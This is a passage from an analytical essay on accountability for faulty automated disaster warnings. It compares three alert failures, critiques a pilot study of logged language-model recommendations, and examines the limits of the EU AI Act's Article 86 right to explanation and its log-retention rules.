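| | Time until a detailed cause was public | Where the error came from | What stayed unknown |
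|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | About four months | Network and software; staff wrote a vague message | What disrupted the network |
| Turkey | About 29 months | Software | How the new version would do in another very large earthquake |
| Nevada | 40 days | Communications, a sensor and software safeguards | Why the communications failed |

No one in these accounts pressed the wrong button, but people wrote the software, chose its safeguards and decided how much to test it, and some of them may still be responsible. An investigator who traces the fault to the software still has to ask who should have prevented it.

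The cases partly support Karlan and Kugelberg. In Los Angeles, Genasys says its safeguards were working months before the public learned what they were for, so the repair didn't depend on anyone's right to an explanation. But the company and the county both had more reason to repair the system than to publicise the details, which came out because members of Congress asked. In Turkey, BBC reporters spent months looking for anyone who had received the strongest alert before the first earthquake and found nobody. This cast doubt on Google's claim long before its researchers published the figures.

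None of the three accounts lists a machine-learned model as a cause. One was involved in the 2026 case of the Alabama county's graphic with the false "sting jet", where both the chatbot and the manager who published the graphic contributed to the error. To reconstruct that error, an investigator would need the manager's exact request, any forecast included with it, and the version of the chatbot. No official reconstruction of a wrong evacuation order from a machine-learned system seems to exist yet, so the dam's investigator would have few precedents to follow.

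### A pilot that logged everything

Good records might also make officials more willing to use a system. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, which combines hazard and population data into a risk score and uses a language model to recommend actions to residents, volunteers and city staff. In interviews, municipal staff wanted to know who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. During a pilot with a city, the system therefore logged every recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. Staff rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

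Lim writes that logging increased trust, but the evidence for this is very weak. Lim doesn't report how many staff gave the trust rating, or any rating from staff who used the same system without a log. In a user study of 52 people, trust was higher in Climate RADAR than in a conventional system (4.41 against 3.38), but the study tested the whole design rather than logging alone. Lim, the report's only author, is also assessing a system that the report presents as its own contribution.

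Even in a well-designed trial, logs might raise trust for the wrong reason. Staff may feel safer because they can use a log to prove that they only did what the system recommended, whether or not its recommendations were good.

Climate RADAR's records include hashes of the data, the model and the instructions given to it, which is a practice worth copying. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator at the dam could use one to confirm that the model she received was the one that had issued the order. Even with hashes, the log Lim describes for the pilot would include the time, version and data sources but not which roads the system rejected or whether anyone could have stopped it.

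### Article 86

Lim states too broadly that the European Union's AI Act treats disaster-related decision systems as high-risk. The overstatement matters for anyone hoping to use Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when she is affected by a decision that an organisation based on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system, rather than its developer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Such an explanation is closer to Vredenburgh's general account than to the full record an investigator needs. Other laws can restrict the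 right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Suppose a patient's ambulance came late because software had given her emergency call a low priority. She would have a good claim, because that use is on the list. The resident below the dam probably has no claim. Even if the dam system is on the list as a safety component of the water or electricity supply, it would count as critical infrastructure, which Article 86 expressly excludes.

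It is unclear whether the right applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is outside that chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them appear to be among those postponed until December 2027. An organisation asked for an explanation today could argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system to explain, and no court seems to have decided the point.

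The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the Nevada and Los Angeles explanations, but Google's came after 29 months, when an organisation that kept its logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted them. A city that writes its own rules for a dam system should first require that the records of every evacuation order be kept until the investigation is over.
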